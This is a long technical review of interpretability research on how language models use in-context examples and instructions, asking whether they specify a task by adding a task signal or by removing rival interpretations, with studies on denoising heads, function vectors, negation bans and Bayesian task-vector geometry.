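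But that is information about the intended task, and the removal hypothesis is about rival tasks. To show that the state for "Donald Trump" holds several tasks' answers, the researchers could have trained separate filters for gender, profession and country on the same names at the same layer. They couldn't do this with any of the nine datasets. SST-2 and SST-5 come closest because both consist of film reviews, but both are labeled for sentiment, on a two-point and a five-point scale respectively. The evidence for rivals is mainly the Trump prompt, where several labels had high logits. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) notes about research of this kind that being able to decode task information from hidden states doesn't show whether the examples in a prompt uniquely identify the task.

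Cho and colleagues answer the objection that the filter might not remove very much. If the hidden states varied only along a few directions, and the filter kept those, a narrow filter could pass almost everything. They checked this with principal components, the directions along which a cloud of points varies most. Even the best possible filter of rank r would lose the variation outside the top r components, which puts a lower bound on the loss. The actual filters lost more than this minimum, since the directions in W_enc overlapped little with the top 64 components. These checks show that the filters discard a lot, but they don't show whether the filters also add something, because a filter that wrote the labels itself would pass the same checks.

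Yang, Cho and colleagues trained their task vectors in much the same way, but they added each vector to the hidden state without deleting anything. These vectors worked about as well as examples in the prompt, so a model can evidently answer correctly without examples even when nothing is deleted at the layer where the vector is added.

A stricter version of the filter would have no bias and would constrain W_dec so that the whole map is an orthogonal projection, which could only remove components of the state. If this filter still scored near 0.88 on "positive" and "negative", that would be much stronger evidence that the zero-shot state contains the answer and that something else masks it.

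### Measuring ordinary runs

Even a perfect filter would only show that removal can specify a task. Whether examples work this way is a separate question, and Cho and colleagues approach it by measuring how hidden states vary as they add examples. They collect the last token's state for many different inputs, which gives a cloud of points at each layer, and compute two ratios:

- **Eccentricity** is the share of the cloud's total variance that lies along its first principal component. They use it to measure how much information the model has removed.
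- **Covariance flux** is the total variance of the states after the researchers apply the trained filter, divided by their total variance before. They use it to measure whether the model has removed the right information. The filter is only a measuring instrument here and doesn't alter the run.

Suppose a cloud has a variance of 4 along the sentiment direction and 3 along each of two others, and the filter keeps the sentiment direction unchanged. Both ratios are then 4/10, or 40%. If examples shrink the other two variances to 1 each, both ratios rise to 4/6, or 67%. They would also rise if the sentiment variance grew and the others stayed the same.

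On SST-2, both ratios rose with the number of examples, mainly in the middle and late layers of Llama 3.2-1B. Eccentricity reached about 60%. In the later layers, covariance flux followed accuracy closely, and the two levelled off at the same number of examples.

As more examples were added, eccentricity fell and then rose on SST-2, but only rose on MR. With no examples, positive and negative SST-2 snippets differed along the third principal component at layer 13, so two other kinds of variation were larger. By four examples, when eccentricity was lowest, the sentiments differed along the first component. Cho and colleagues' explanation is that the model first shrinks the large irrelevant variation, which makes the cloud rounder, and only then does sentiment stand out. MR states separated along the first component from the start, probably because MR consists of full sentences with a clear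 opinion, while SST-2 includes fragments such as "video, and".

This is more informative than the ratios alone. It suggests that the sentiment was a minor part of the bare prompt's state, and that its rank changed with a handful of examples. It doesn't show what the larger components were. They might have reflected rival tasks, or merely the length and style of the snippet.

The researchers then changed the labels in the examples. When they drew labels at random from the permitted set, removal was weaker by the eccentricity measure than with correct labels, and the average accuracy of Llama 3.2-1B fell from 71.0% to 64.3%. When none of the examples had the correct label for the final question, accuracy fell to 14.5%, but removal was stronger than with ordinary examples. Cho and colleagues suggest that a smaller set of labels specifies a narrower task, so the model treats more of its information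 as redundant.

Weaker removal goes with lower accuracy, but so does stronger removal, which the researchers attribute to a departure from the "optimal range". They don't say in advance where that range lies, so the hypothesis is rather hard to refute.

The stronger effect on tasks with two labels also has a simpler explanation. If the right label is absent from the examples, every positive review follows eight examples marked "negative", and every negative review follows eight marked "positive". Heads that copy labels would write "negative" into half of the hidden states and "positive" into the other half. That alone would spread the hidden states along a single direction and raise eccentricity, without removing any information. The effect was weaker on tasks with more than two labels. Both this explanation and Cho and colleagues' predict that, this one because the examples for each question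 would contain a mixture of the other labels.

The results for written instructions fit a general theory of removal least well. Llama 3.2-1B's accuracy on MR rose from 0% to 42.2% when the prompt asked it to predict the sentiment, and to 46.7% when the prompt also listed the two labels. But both ratios stayed close to their zero-shot values. Instructions that listed the labels raised average accuracy in all six models. In *文脈内学習におけるタスク指向情報除去のメカニズム*, a short Japanese version of their paper, 趙, 楊 and colleagues (2026) conclude that only examples cause this removal.

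If so, a prompt can specify a task fairly well without it. But adding the same vector to every hidden state moves the whole cloud without changing its shape, so neither ratio changes. An instruction could therefore add a strong, fixed signal for "sentiment" to every state and appear, by these measures, to have had no effect. Examples may both reshape the cloud and add a fixed task signal, but this experiment would detect only the reshaping.

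### Denoising heads

The rise in covariance flux might be a side effect of some other process that makes the model more accurate. To test whether it matters, Cho and colleagues looked for the attention heads that produce it. They set one head's output to zero, measured the flux again at the same layer, and repeated this for each head. A head is a "denoising head" if zeroing it lowered the flux by more than 5%. They then switched off all the denoising heads together and compared the effect with that of switching off the same number of random heads in each layer.

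The comparison includes the condition that originally motivated the paper, in which the right label is absent from the examples. A common explanation of in-context learning relies on induction heads, which find earlier occurrences of the current token and copy what came next. At the last colon, they would copy the labels that followed earlier colons, so they couldn't produce a label that never appeared. Yet Llama 3.2-1B scored 14.5% without the right label, compared with 1.0% when it had no examples, so something other than copying must be helping.

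The table gives average accuracy over the six classification tasks, with eight examples in the prompt:

| Model | Examples | All heads on | Denoising heads off | Random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | Drawn at random | 71.0% | 55.0% | 67.3% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | Right label absent | 14.5% | 1.1% | 10.7% |
| Llama 3-8B | Drawn at random | 77.6% | 72.1% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3-8B | Right label absent | 21.7% | 7.5% | 18.9% |
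| Qwen 2.5-3B | Drawn at random | 74.0% | 68.4% | 74.3% |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | Right label absent | 23.5% | 11.6% | 26.8% |
| Qwen 2.5-3B Instruct | Drawn at random | 77.2% | 75.6% | 77.3% |
| Qwen 2.5-3B Instruct | Right label absent | 48.7% | 37.5% | 46.3% |

The effect is large for Llama 3.2-1B and doesn't depend much on the 5% cutoff. In the setting tested, a wide range of cutoffs separated denoising heads from random ones.

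The effect shrinks in the other models. For Qwen 2.5-3B Instruct with randomly drawn examples, accuracy was 1.7 points lower without the denoising heads than without random heads, but the results for random heads had a spread of 1.9 points. When the examples always included the right label, the gap was only 0.5 points, again less than the spread. In both settings, switching off the denoising heads did not clearly hurt accuracy more than switching off random heads. These results may understate the effect, because the researchers searched all 16 layers of Llama 3.2-1B but only 7 of 32 in Llama 3-8B and 18 of 36 in the Qwen models, so they may have missed many of the relevant heads.

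The averages for the absent label also combine widely varying results. For Llama 3.2-1B, nearly all of the 14.5% comes from MR (44.9%), AGNews (23.8%) and SST-2 (15.1%), and the other three datasets were below 3% before the researchers switched anything off. On MR, switching off random heads lowered accuracy by 17 points, compared with nearly 44 for the denoising heads. Examples without the right label don't always help. Llama 3-13B Instruct scored 63.5% on SST-2 with no examples and 29.6% with eight examples that lacked the right label, so the remaining accuracy in that case may not come from the examples.

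Still, in the smallest model these heads clearly matter, and they matter most when copying can't help. They also rarely overlap with induction heads. But the ablation can't show that they matter *because* they remove something. A head that writes sentiment information into the subspace the filter reads can also qualify, since switching it off would reduce the variance there and lower the flux. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026), which studies three small Pythia models on two rule-following tasks, divides heads into "writers" and "cancellers", but covariance flux doesn't distinguish between them.

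The denoising head studied most closely appears to add information rather than remove it. Head 15 in layer 9 of Llama 3.2-1B qualified as a denoising head on several datasets. In SST-2 prompts, its attention from the last token went almost entirely to the final review rather than the examples, and mainly to the review's opinion words. Cho and colleagues call this local re-encoding. The examples affect it indirectly, by changing the last token's query and therefore which words the head attends to.

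If the head attends to "rewarding" and not to the plot summary, it adds more sentiment information to the last token's state and leaves the existing contents in place. The paper describes the mechanism as amplifying the task-related representations and so "relatively" reducing the irrelevant ones. By that description, the head adds a signal and doesn't cancel a rival interpretation's component, though the paper presents the re-encoding as a prototype that needs further investigation.

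Cho and colleagues conclude that induction heads and denoising heads together account for almost all of in-context learning, since accuracy in Llama 3.2-1B fell nearly to zero without the denoising heads when copying couldn't help. But their appendix describes a head that belongs to neither group, head 11 in layer 6, and switching it off caused a very large drop in accuracy. At the last colon, this head attends to the earlier colons and copies their states, from which researchers usually extract task vectors. Cho and colleagues suggest that the head combines these states into an updated task vector, which might partly explain why more examples help. So the model that provides the best evidence for removal also seems to have a head that adds a task signal from the examples.

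### A missing signal or a buried one

Three of the four researchers, Yang, Cho and Inoue, reached a different diagnosis of zero-shot failure in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025), a paper from the same period. It distinguishes task recognition, which is knowing which labels the task uses (such as "positive" and "negative"), from task learning, which is knowing which label goes with which input.

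They look for heads that do each job by comparing each head's output with the labels' unembedding vectors, which are the directions that raise the labels' logits. A head's recognition score is the length of its output's projection onto the subspace that these vectors span. Its learning score is higher when more of that projection separates the right label from the wrong ones. A head that raises "positive" and "negative" equally can therefore score well on recognition but not on learning.

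In Llama 3-8B, switching off the top 3% of recognition heads cut the share of answers that were permitted labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Switching off the top learning heads cut accuracy by about 30% but reduced that share by only about 10%, so the model still mostly answered with permitted labels but chose the wrong one more often. The researchers also scrambled the letters of the example texts, which left the labels visible but destroyed their connection to the inputs. After that, switching off the learning heads hardly mattered, while switching off the recognition heads was as harmful as before.

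They then added the recognition heads' outputs from few-shot runs to bare prompts, which raised accuracy to few-shot levels. Adding the learning heads' outputs helped less. Yang, Cho and Inoue conclude that bare prompts fail mainly because task recognition is too weak, meaning that the state lacks a strong enough signal for the label words, which the recognition heads supply. Cho and colleagues had concluded instead that the task information is present but other information obscures it.

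The geometry alone can't show whether a hidden state needs more task signal or less of everything else. Suppose a hidden state is (1, 4), with 1 unit in the task subspace and 4 units outside it. Its cosine similarity with the task subspace is 0.24. Adding 3 units of task signal gives (4, 4), and removing 3 units of everything else gives (1, 1). Both changes raise the similarity to 0.71. However, the intervention in this study was an addition, and it was enough.

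Both processes could still happen in the same run. Recognition heads overlap heavily with induction heads but denoising heads rarely do, so the two studies probably found mostly different heads. Recognizing the label set also matters most when the task has one. When the task was to write a short film review with a given sentiment, adding the learning heads' outputs improved the reviews more than adding the recognition heads' outputs did.

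### Tasks with a different answer for every input

The filter did not help on one kind of task. Cho and colleagues trained filters of various widths on a list of countries and their capitals, and measured the loss, which is lower when the model gives the right answer more probability. None of the filters reduced the loss below that of the unfiltered model, although a narrow filter did so on a list of people and their professions.

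They explain the difference by how many inputs share an answer. Thousands of people are painters, so a map from names to professions can discard everything that distinguishes one painter from another. Each capital belongs to one country, so you can work out the input "Japan" from the answer "Tokyo". Because a map from countries to capitals loses no information about the input, the researchers conclude that models don't do such tasks by removal. Consistent with this, eccentricity in ordinary runs showed a clear removal pattern for professions as the number of examples grew, but no visible rise for capitals. Dong and colleagues had also found that tasks which need a full-rank map are hard to specify with a single vector.

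The argument is sound for information in the strict sense, but the removal hypothesis was about information in a looser sense. Examples of capitals could lead a model to discard "yen" and "Japanese" from the state for Japan and keep "Tokyo". The state would still identify the country, but later layers could no longer read the rival answers from it. One-to-one answers don't rule out this kind of removal, which is the kind that would settle an ambiguous prompt.

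The failure of the wide filters needs another explanation anyway. A filter whose inner dimension is at least as large as that of the hidden state h can learn to leave h unchanged and use its bias to add a fixed vector, which is the same as adding a task vector. Todd and colleagues got models to name capitals by adding function vectors to bare prompts, so a wide enough filter should have been able to do better than no filter.

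The filter may have fallen short on capitals because of the block on attention. In an ordinary run, heads in the later layers can retrieve "Tokyo" from the token "Japan". With the filter in place, the last token can't attend to "Japan", so it can only use information that has already reached it. The model without a filter, which set the standard to beat, didn't have this restriction. The training set may also have been too small for a wide filter, because there are so few countries. Repeating the experiment without the block would show whether the one-to-one structure caused the failure. It might also show that the success on professions depends on how early the model retrieves them.

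The bare translation prompt, "sentence: …, translation:", leaves the target language open, so it is underspecified in a way that "sentiment:" is not. As the number of English-to-Chinese examples changed, eccentricity in Llama 3.2-1B changed much as it had in classification. Cho and colleagues interpret this as the removal of the other languages, starting with the model's default language. But they couldn't train a linear filter that worked for translation, which they attribute to the more complicated structure of full-sentence outputs. Without a filter, they couldn't measure covariance flux or find denoising heads, so the evidence on translation is limited to one variance ratio, eccentricity.

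The rest of the positive evidence comes from tasks with short answers, mostly one word from a list of two to five, in models of at most 13 billion parameters. The researchers did not test in any of the three steps whether a specific rival, such as "President", becomes harder to recover from the hidden state once the prompt contains examples of "Male" and "Female".

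## Do written instructions work the way examples do?

Most of the experiments so far used prompts with examples, and instructions may work differently. When Cho and colleagues gave a model an instruction in place of examples, its accuracy rose, but their two measures of removal hardly changed. If instructions work mainly by adding a signal, researchers should be able to extract that signal from one run and add it to another.

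### Extracting a task from an instruction

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues tried this in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* They adapted the function-vector method of Todd and colleagues, which picks out attention heads by restoring their average outputs in runs on prompts with shuffled labels. An instruction has no labels to shuffle, so they made two changes:

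1. They showed a large model, Llama-3.1-405B, examples of a task and had it write many instructions, such as "Map country names to their capitals". They kept the five that worked best and averaged each head's output over 100 prompts with them.
2. Instead of shuffling labels, they replaced the instruction with uninformative text of similar length and probability. This was a random string of tokens, a passage from Wikipedia or an instruction for another task.

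They then summed the averages of the 20 heads with the largest effects across tasks. When the model ran on bare questions, they added this sum a third of the way through its layers.

Across about 50 simple tasks, adding the vectors raised accuracy on bare questions from below 20% to above 50% in the best models, so an instruction produces a signal that works by addition. But the instructions themselves did much better, averaging 85% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which means a single vector captures only part of what they contribute.

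The vectors worked best in models that had gone through post-training, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. In the OLMo-2 models, whose developers publish a version from each stage, the vectors improved after training on sample answers and again after training on pairs of answers with one marked as better. In three cases, adding a post-trained model's vector to its base version raised accuracy nearly as much as adding it to the post-trained model did. Those base models could evidently use the task signal, though they were worse at producing it from an instruction.

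### Shared and separate heads

The top 20 heads that Davidson and colleagues selected for instructions and the top 20 for examples had only 7 in common in the three-billion-parameter Llama models and 4 in the eight-billion-parameter ones. That is still more than ten times the overlap expected by chance, since these models have 672 and 1,024 heads. On average, the example heads had effects two to five times as large as those of the instruction heads, which suggests that models distribute the processing of an instruction over more heads.

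The researchers then built mixed vectors by choosing heads with one kind of prompt and averaging their outputs over the other kind. Accuracy always fell, but usually by less when they chose the heads with instructions and averaged the outputs over examples than when they did the reverse. The instruction heads therefore carry some task information in example prompts too, although few of them rank in the top 20 for those prompts.

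Adding the instruction vector and the example vector to the same run worked better than adding either one alone, except in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. This fits the common practice of giving a model both an instruction and examples. But adding the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well, so part of the gain came from adding a larger vector rather than from combining different information.

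Yang and colleagues found that 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same for instructions as for examples. This seems to contradict Davidson and colleagues, who found an overlap of 4 in 20 in Yang and colleagues' main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the two studies looked for different heads. Yang and colleagues counted any head whose output translated into a word for the task on at least a tenth of the prompts, and they found that these were mostly not the function-vector heads. Davidson and colleagues counted only the 20 heads that did most to produce the right answer, so a head that ranked 15th for examples and 25th for instructions would not count as shared.

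The low overlap may also come partly from the choice of uninformative prompts. Examples with shuffled labels still show the format and the possible answers, so the search favours heads that connect questions with the right answers. With a Wikipedia passage, which shows neither, heads that supply the format can also score well. Davidson and colleagues found similar heads with all three kinds of uninformative text, but none of the three shows both the format and the possible answers.

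The most likely explanation is that instructions and examples activate some of the same attention heads for identifying the task, along with other heads that depend on which kind of prompt the user gives. Neither study shows what happens to the rival tasks.

### What happens to the rival tasks

*The Geometry of Prompting* (Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues, 2025) measured rival tasks, using a kind of dataset that Cho and colleagues didn't have. It contains 1,000 generated sentences, each with a sentiment, a topic and an intent (such as sarcastic or literal), and five possible labels for each of the three. The topic and the intent are rivals when the prompt asks for the sentiment, because all three apply to the same sentence.

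The researchers used manifold capacity to measure how easily a linear classifier could separate a task's five classes. They projected the hidden states onto random directions and estimated how many directions the classifier needed to separate one class from the rest. Capacity is the number of classes divided by the number of directions needed. For five classes, it is 0.5 if the classifier needs 10 directions and 0.25 if it needs 20.

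In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, an instruction raised the capacity for the intended task at the last token, starting at about layer 8, and examples raised it further. Yet the instruction gave better accuracy than five or fewer examples, probably because it listed the permitted labels. With five examples, accuracy ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.6 depending on the choice of examples, while capacity hardly changed. The model had separated the classes even in the low-accuracy runs, but it did not turn that separation into the right words.

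Examples also changed the hidden states of the input sentence, not only those of the last token. In the early and middle layers, they made the classes easier to separate in the sentence's states, whereas an instruction had little effect there. Examples of a rival task also helped, but less. Similar sentences in the prompt therefore seem to improve the model's representation of the next one, whichever task they illustrate.

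In the later layers, however, the capacity for the other tasks at the last token fell as the researchers added examples of one task. The fall was much larger with soft prompts, which are short sequences of vectors trained by gradient descent and placed before the input in place of words. Kirsanov and colleagues suggest that the model drops features for irrelevant tasks to separate the relevant classes better.

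This is more direct evidence for removal than Cho and colleagues' variance ratios, because it concerns specific rival interpretations. But capacity, like those ratios, is a relative measure. If the model made the differences in sentiment larger and left the differences in topic alone, topics could still become harder to separate, because random projections mix the two. Lower capacity also doesn't show that the topic was erased, since a probe with access to the whole hidden state might still find it.

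Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, asked what kind of operation a change of instruction performs. They ran the same stories through a model with the question "What topic is this text about?" and then with "What emotion does this text express?" They looked for a single map that would turn the first set of last-token states into the second, starting with the simplest:

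- **Translation** adds the same vector to every state.
- **Rigid maps** can also rotate or reflect the states and rescale them.
- **Affine maps** can also mix directions, and stretch or shrink some more than others.
- **Nonlinear maps** have still more freedom.

They did this for three language models and, with pictures, for three models that also process images. Translation, which adds the same vector to every state, explained the largest share of the change. But it leaves the distances between states the same, so it can't bring together the states for stories that express the same emotion. Affine maps were the first to come close to reproducing this clustering.

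The researchers then ran the model on the first question and replaced the last token's state with its mapped version. Translation alone, which adds a vector to the state, moved the answers substantially towards the second task, and more flexible maps moved them further. Adding a vector therefore reproduces much of an instruction's effect, but not all of it.

The rest is not necessarily the removal of rival interpretations, since an affine map can amplify the intended task as well as project out a direction. Cheng and Kriegeskorte found that instructions change the shape of the cloud of hidden states, a change that Cho and colleagues barely detected. However, Cheng and Kriegeskorte compared one question with another, while Cho and colleagues compared an instruction with a bare prompt.

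### Telling a model what not to mention

An instruction such as "do not mention X" seems a good candidate for removing a concept from the hidden state, if any prompt does, but it also names the concept. The psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues showed in 1987 that people told not to think of a white bear can find the thought harder to avoid.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for something similar in language models. They combined 17 concepts, including knives, self-harm and white bears, with 136 requests such as "Describe an arctic environment." Each request appeared in five versions:

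- with nothing added
- with an order to include the concept ("Include white bear in the description.")
- with a direct ban ("Do not mention white bear.")
- with an indirect ban, on "a large white mammal living in arctic regions"
- with an unrelated ban ("Do not mention flowers.")

For each concept and layer, the researchers trained a linear probe to distinguish texts about the concept from similar texts without it. The negative examples included near misses, such as a sentence about an "arctic predator", so that the probe would not respond to every mention of the Arctic. The probe gives a score from 0 to 1. They left out runs in which the model broke the ban.

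For Mistral and Gemma, the paper reports only the indirect ban. The table gives scores averaged over all layers, with hidden states averaged over all tokens. The last two columns give the largest difference at any layer between the indirect ban and no mention, first in score and then as Cohen's d, which expresses the difference in standard deviations. A d of 0.8 conventionally counts as large.

| Model | No mention | Indirect ban | Order to include | Largest difference | Cohen's d |
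|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.138 | 0.553 | 0.772 | 0.511 (layer 1) | 1.25 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.088 | 0.459 | 0.550 | 0.526 (layer 0) | 1.33 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.131 | 0.537 | 0.708 | 0.481 (layer 28) | 1.53 |

With a direct ban, the largest difference in Llama was 0.632 (d = 2.11), at layer 1. All three models represented the concept much more strongly with a ban than with no mention of it. But they represented it even more strongly when the prompt asked for it, so this is not the full white bear effect, in which a ban would make a concept more active than a request would.

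Much of the difference comes from the words in the prompt. The largest difference in Mistral appeared at layer 0, which holds the tokens' starting vectors before the model has processed them, so the probe must have been responding to individual words like "mammal". When Ramnauth and Scassellati looked only at the concept's tokens in Llama, the probe scored 0.802 at layer 0 for both the direct ban and the order to include the concept. By layer 12, the score was 0.830 for the ban and 0.903 for the order, so the concept was slightly weaker under the ban than under the order.

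The last token is a better place to measure, because the model predicts its next word from there. In Llama, the direct ban raised the score at the last token from 0.389 to 0.667 at layer 3 (d = 0.72), and the effect faded in deeper layers. Even this increase may be due to word order, since "Do not mention white bear" ends with the concept, while "Include white bear in the description" ends with other words and scored only 0.366 at that layer. A fairer comparison would name the concept in the same place without forbidding it.

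Other experiments avoid this problem by measuring how strongly the model represents a concept in the text it writes, so the probe isn't just detecting the word in the prompt. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude models to write an unrelated sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about a given word. The models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) used similar instructions and found that in later layers the concept's representation stayed above its baseline even when the instruction was not to think about it.

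Telling a model not to mention a concept can leave that concept more active than if the prompt had never named it, even when the words "do not" weaken it. Suppose a request to describe the Arctic produces 1 unit of "white bear" in the hidden state. Naming the bear adds 4 units, and "do not" leads the model to cancel 2 of them. That leaves 3 units, which is less than the 5 it would have without "do not" but more than the original 1. Attention heads that copy fairly indiscriminately from earlier tokens would be enough to carry the concept forward. The model may also need the concept to follow the instruction, since it needs some record of which word to avoid.

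### Whether the concept affected the output

Ramnauth and Scassellati also looked for traces of the forbidden concept in Llama's answers. They counted how often the answers named it and measured how similar in meaning the answers were to it:

| Added to the request | Answers that named the concept | Similarity to the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 0.275 |
| Order to include it | 48.3% | 0.395 |
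| Direct ban | 0% | 0.284 |
| Indirect ban | 0% | 0.282 |
| Unrelated ban | 12.3% | 0.299 |

When a request directly banned mentioning a concept, the answers were slightly more similar to that concept than answers to the same request with no added instruction, by 0.012 (d = 0.23). The paper interprets this as the concept leaking into the output. For example, models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and safety planning.

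But telling a model not to mention something unrelated (flowers) made its answers more similar to the concept (white bears, for example) than telling it not to mention the concept itself. The small rise with a direct ban could therefore be an effect of bans in general. Compared with the unrelated ban, the direct ban moved the answers away from the concept.

Excluding failed runs makes both comparisons less certain. The figures for the direct ban come from 375 answers, while those for the unrelated ban and for no ban come from 408. If the missing 33 answers all broke the ban, the true failure rate was about 8% instead of zero, which is close to the 10% with no ban. Leaving out answers that broke the ban would also lower the average similarity for the direct ban. Ramnauth and Scassellati say their results don't establish whether the persisting concept affects what the model writes. Testing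 this would require changing the concept's strength inside the model and seeing whether the answers change.

### Working out what "not" applies to

To follow a ban, a model has to recognise the negation and work out which words it covers. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested whether function vectors can specify these two tasks. They used sentences from reviews, such as "I do not call customer service often." The tasks were to find the negation word, "not", and to identify the part of the sentence it covers, "call customer service often", for instance by giving its last word.

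Researchers extracted vectors from prompts with ten examples, then added them to runs without examples in GPT-J and Qwen3-4B. They scored only sentences the model had got right with examples. With vectors for finding the negation word, accuracy was about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen. With vectors for finding the words it negates, accuracy was between 0% and 50%, depending on the model and the answer format.

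A single added vector therefore seems able to specify "find the negation" but usually not "find what the negation applies to". It may fail at the second partly because some formats require long answers, which function vectors handle less well. The vectors also come from examples of a labelling task, and a model could obey "do not mention knives" without being able to label the words that "not" applies to. Still, the result suggests that a fixed signal for "avoid" would not be enough to follow a ban, because the model also has to connect that signal to the right words in the prompt.

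### What compliance looks like inside the model

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) compared what happens inside Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when it obeys an instruction not to use a word and when it violates one. Each of the 2,500 prompts had one expected answer, as in "The capital of France is ___", and told the model to answer in one word without using the expected one. The more probable the expected word was without the ban, the more often the model used it anyway. The model used the banned word in 5% of answers when that probability was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was 0.8 or higher.

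The ban made the forbidden word more probable in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. Naming a word can therefore prompt the model to use it, but in most failures the ban lowered the word's probability too little or not at all. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so its attention did not explain the failures.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested nine models in *Don't Think of the White Bear* and make the broader claim that bans backfire. They put filler text after "do not mention X" and measured how likely each model then was to say X. Most models were more likely to say X after shorter filler than after the longest, though GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no such effect. But models tend to repeat words that appeared recently in the prompt, so a neutral mention of X could have produced the same pattern.

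Rana's measurements inside the model are more informative. The logit lens, applied to each layer, gave the forbidden word almost no probability until layer 22 (the last layer is 27). When the model obeyed the instruction, the probability then rose, peaked around layer 25 and fell. When it failed, the probability kept rising. For the prompts where the word was most probable to begin with, the feed-forward part of the last layer pushed towards the word even when the model obeyed. It added 9.7 to the word's logit in successes and 12.4 in failures, while attention subtracted 1.2 in successes and 0.8 in failures. So at this layer, successes differed from failures mainly in how much less the feed-forward part pushed towards the word, and only slightly in how much more attention pushed against it.

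Rana then copied the last token's state from a run without the ban into a run with it, one layer at a time. After the last layer, this swap reproduces the answer without the ban, so only the earlier layers are informative. In successful cases, the swap raised the forbidden word's probability by at most 0.07 up to layer 25, and by 0.24 at layer 26. The model could therefore mostly recover from swaps before layer 26. The remaining layers must have read the ban from the prompt again and applied it to a state computed without it.

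To obey a ban on a word, the model has to keep both the ban and the forbidden word available in the prompt's hidden states until nearly the end of the run. In this model, complying with an exclusion therefore seems to depend on keeping the excluded reading available, so compliance doesn't show that the reading has left the hidden state.

Examples could still work by removing rival interpretations, even though a concept can persist after an instruction forbids it. Suppose a user writes "Marie Curie, label (not her country):". The model might never have represented the country task on the bare prompt, but attention heads can now copy the word "country". An example such as "Frida Kahlo, label: painter" rules out the country without naming it, so it doesn't introduce the rival task it is supposed to remove.

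## Can adding and removing be told apart?

The example "Frida Kahlo, label: painter" makes the profession a more likely reading of "Marie Curie, label:" and the country a less likely one. On a Bayesian view of in-context learning, these are the same change. The model assigns a weight to each possible task, and each example multiplies a task's weight by the probability of that example under the task. The weights are then rescaled to sum to one, so one task's weight can rise only if the combined weight of the others falls.

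Suppose that profession, country and gender each start with a weight of 1/3. Suppose also that the label "painter" has a probability of 0.5 if the labels are professions, and 0.01 if they are countries or genders (labels are occasionally wrong). The new weight of the profession is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.01 + 0.01) ≈ 0.96

and the two rivals get about 0.02 each. It makes no sense to ask whether this calculation added weight to the profession or removed it from the rivals. If hidden states work the same way, the addition and removal hypotheses may sometimes be two descriptions of one change. The attention weights that determine how much each example counts have this property too, since they also sum to one.

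### Task vectors that sum to zero

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, tested the Bayesian view on small transformers trained from scratch. In the simplest version, each sequence is a series of rolls of one of three biased dice, and the model has to predict the next roll without being told which die produced the rolls. In the other two versions, the hidden task is a set of probabilities for moving between six symbols (a Markov chain) or the coefficients of a linear regression. At every point in a sequence, Bayes' rule gives the correct weights for the possible tasks, which are called the posterior.

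The researchers defined a task's vector, θ, as the average hidden state late in that task's sequences minus the average over all three tasks. They then described each hidden state as

h ≈ average state + w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + w₃θ₃ + a vector for the current token

where the w's can't be negative and must sum to 1. This description accounted for nearly all the variance in most layers, though only 52–60% in the last two layers of the Markov-chain model. The fitted weights closely followed the posterior as the sequences grew longer.

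To check that the later layers use these weights, the researchers substituted random ones. The models' predictions moved towards the mixture given by the new weights. The KL divergence between the two, a measure of how far apart probability distributions are, fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for the dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for the Markov chains. The substitution worked as well for even mixtures as for lopsided ones, so the models weren't just picking the most likely task.

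In this description, adding one task's vector is the same as subtracting the other two. Each vector is a difference from the common average, so the three sum to zero and θ₁ = −θ₂ − θ₃.

But that equality comes from the definition, and it would hold whichever hypothesis was true. Suppose that the hidden state starts with 2 units of each task, and that late in the sequence the state for the first task is either (5, 2, 2), by addition, or (2, 0, 0), by removal. The other two tasks follow the same pattern:

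| | Late state for task 1 | Average over the three tasks | Task vector θ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | (5, 2, 2) | (3, 3, 3) | (2, −1, −1) |
| Removal | (2, 0, 0) | (0.67, 0.67, 0.67) | (1.33, −0.67, −0.67) |

The two task vectors point in exactly the same direction, but the average rises from 2 to 3 with addition and falls from 2 to 0.67 with removal. Yan and colleagues subtract the average at each position before they fit the weights, so even a perfect match between the weights and the posterior would be compatible with both addition and removal.

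### Tasks outside the training data

Weights that sum to one require a fixed list of tasks. Yan and colleagues also trained models on three common tasks, which made up 90% of the data, and up to 1,024 rare ones. With enough variety, the models could handle tasks they had never seen. The hidden states for these new tasks were nearly perpendicular to the vectors of the three common tasks.

The researchers then suppressed one set of directions at a time, by subtracting a multiple of the hidden state's component along them. The table shows how much of the benefit of context each model lost, where 100% means all of it:

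| Data | Suppressed directions | Loss on common tasks | Loss on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | Common tasks | 211% | 12% |
| Dice | New tasks | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | Common tasks | 132% | 13% |
| Markov chains | New tasks | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | Common tasks | 84% | −1% |
| Regression | New tasks | 3% | 85% |

Losses above 100% mean that the model did worse than with no context. Suppressing random directions did almost no damage (2–3%). The difference is impressive, but the interventions were not pure projections. For the new-task directions, at least, the researchers subtracted more than the whole component, which reverses it.

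For a new task, the trade-off is no longer automatic, because the task's signal can grow in its own directions without shrinking the common-task components. Whether that happens is less clear, because the measure of overlap was the share of the hidden state along the common-task vectors. That share falls if the common-task components shrink or if everything else grows.

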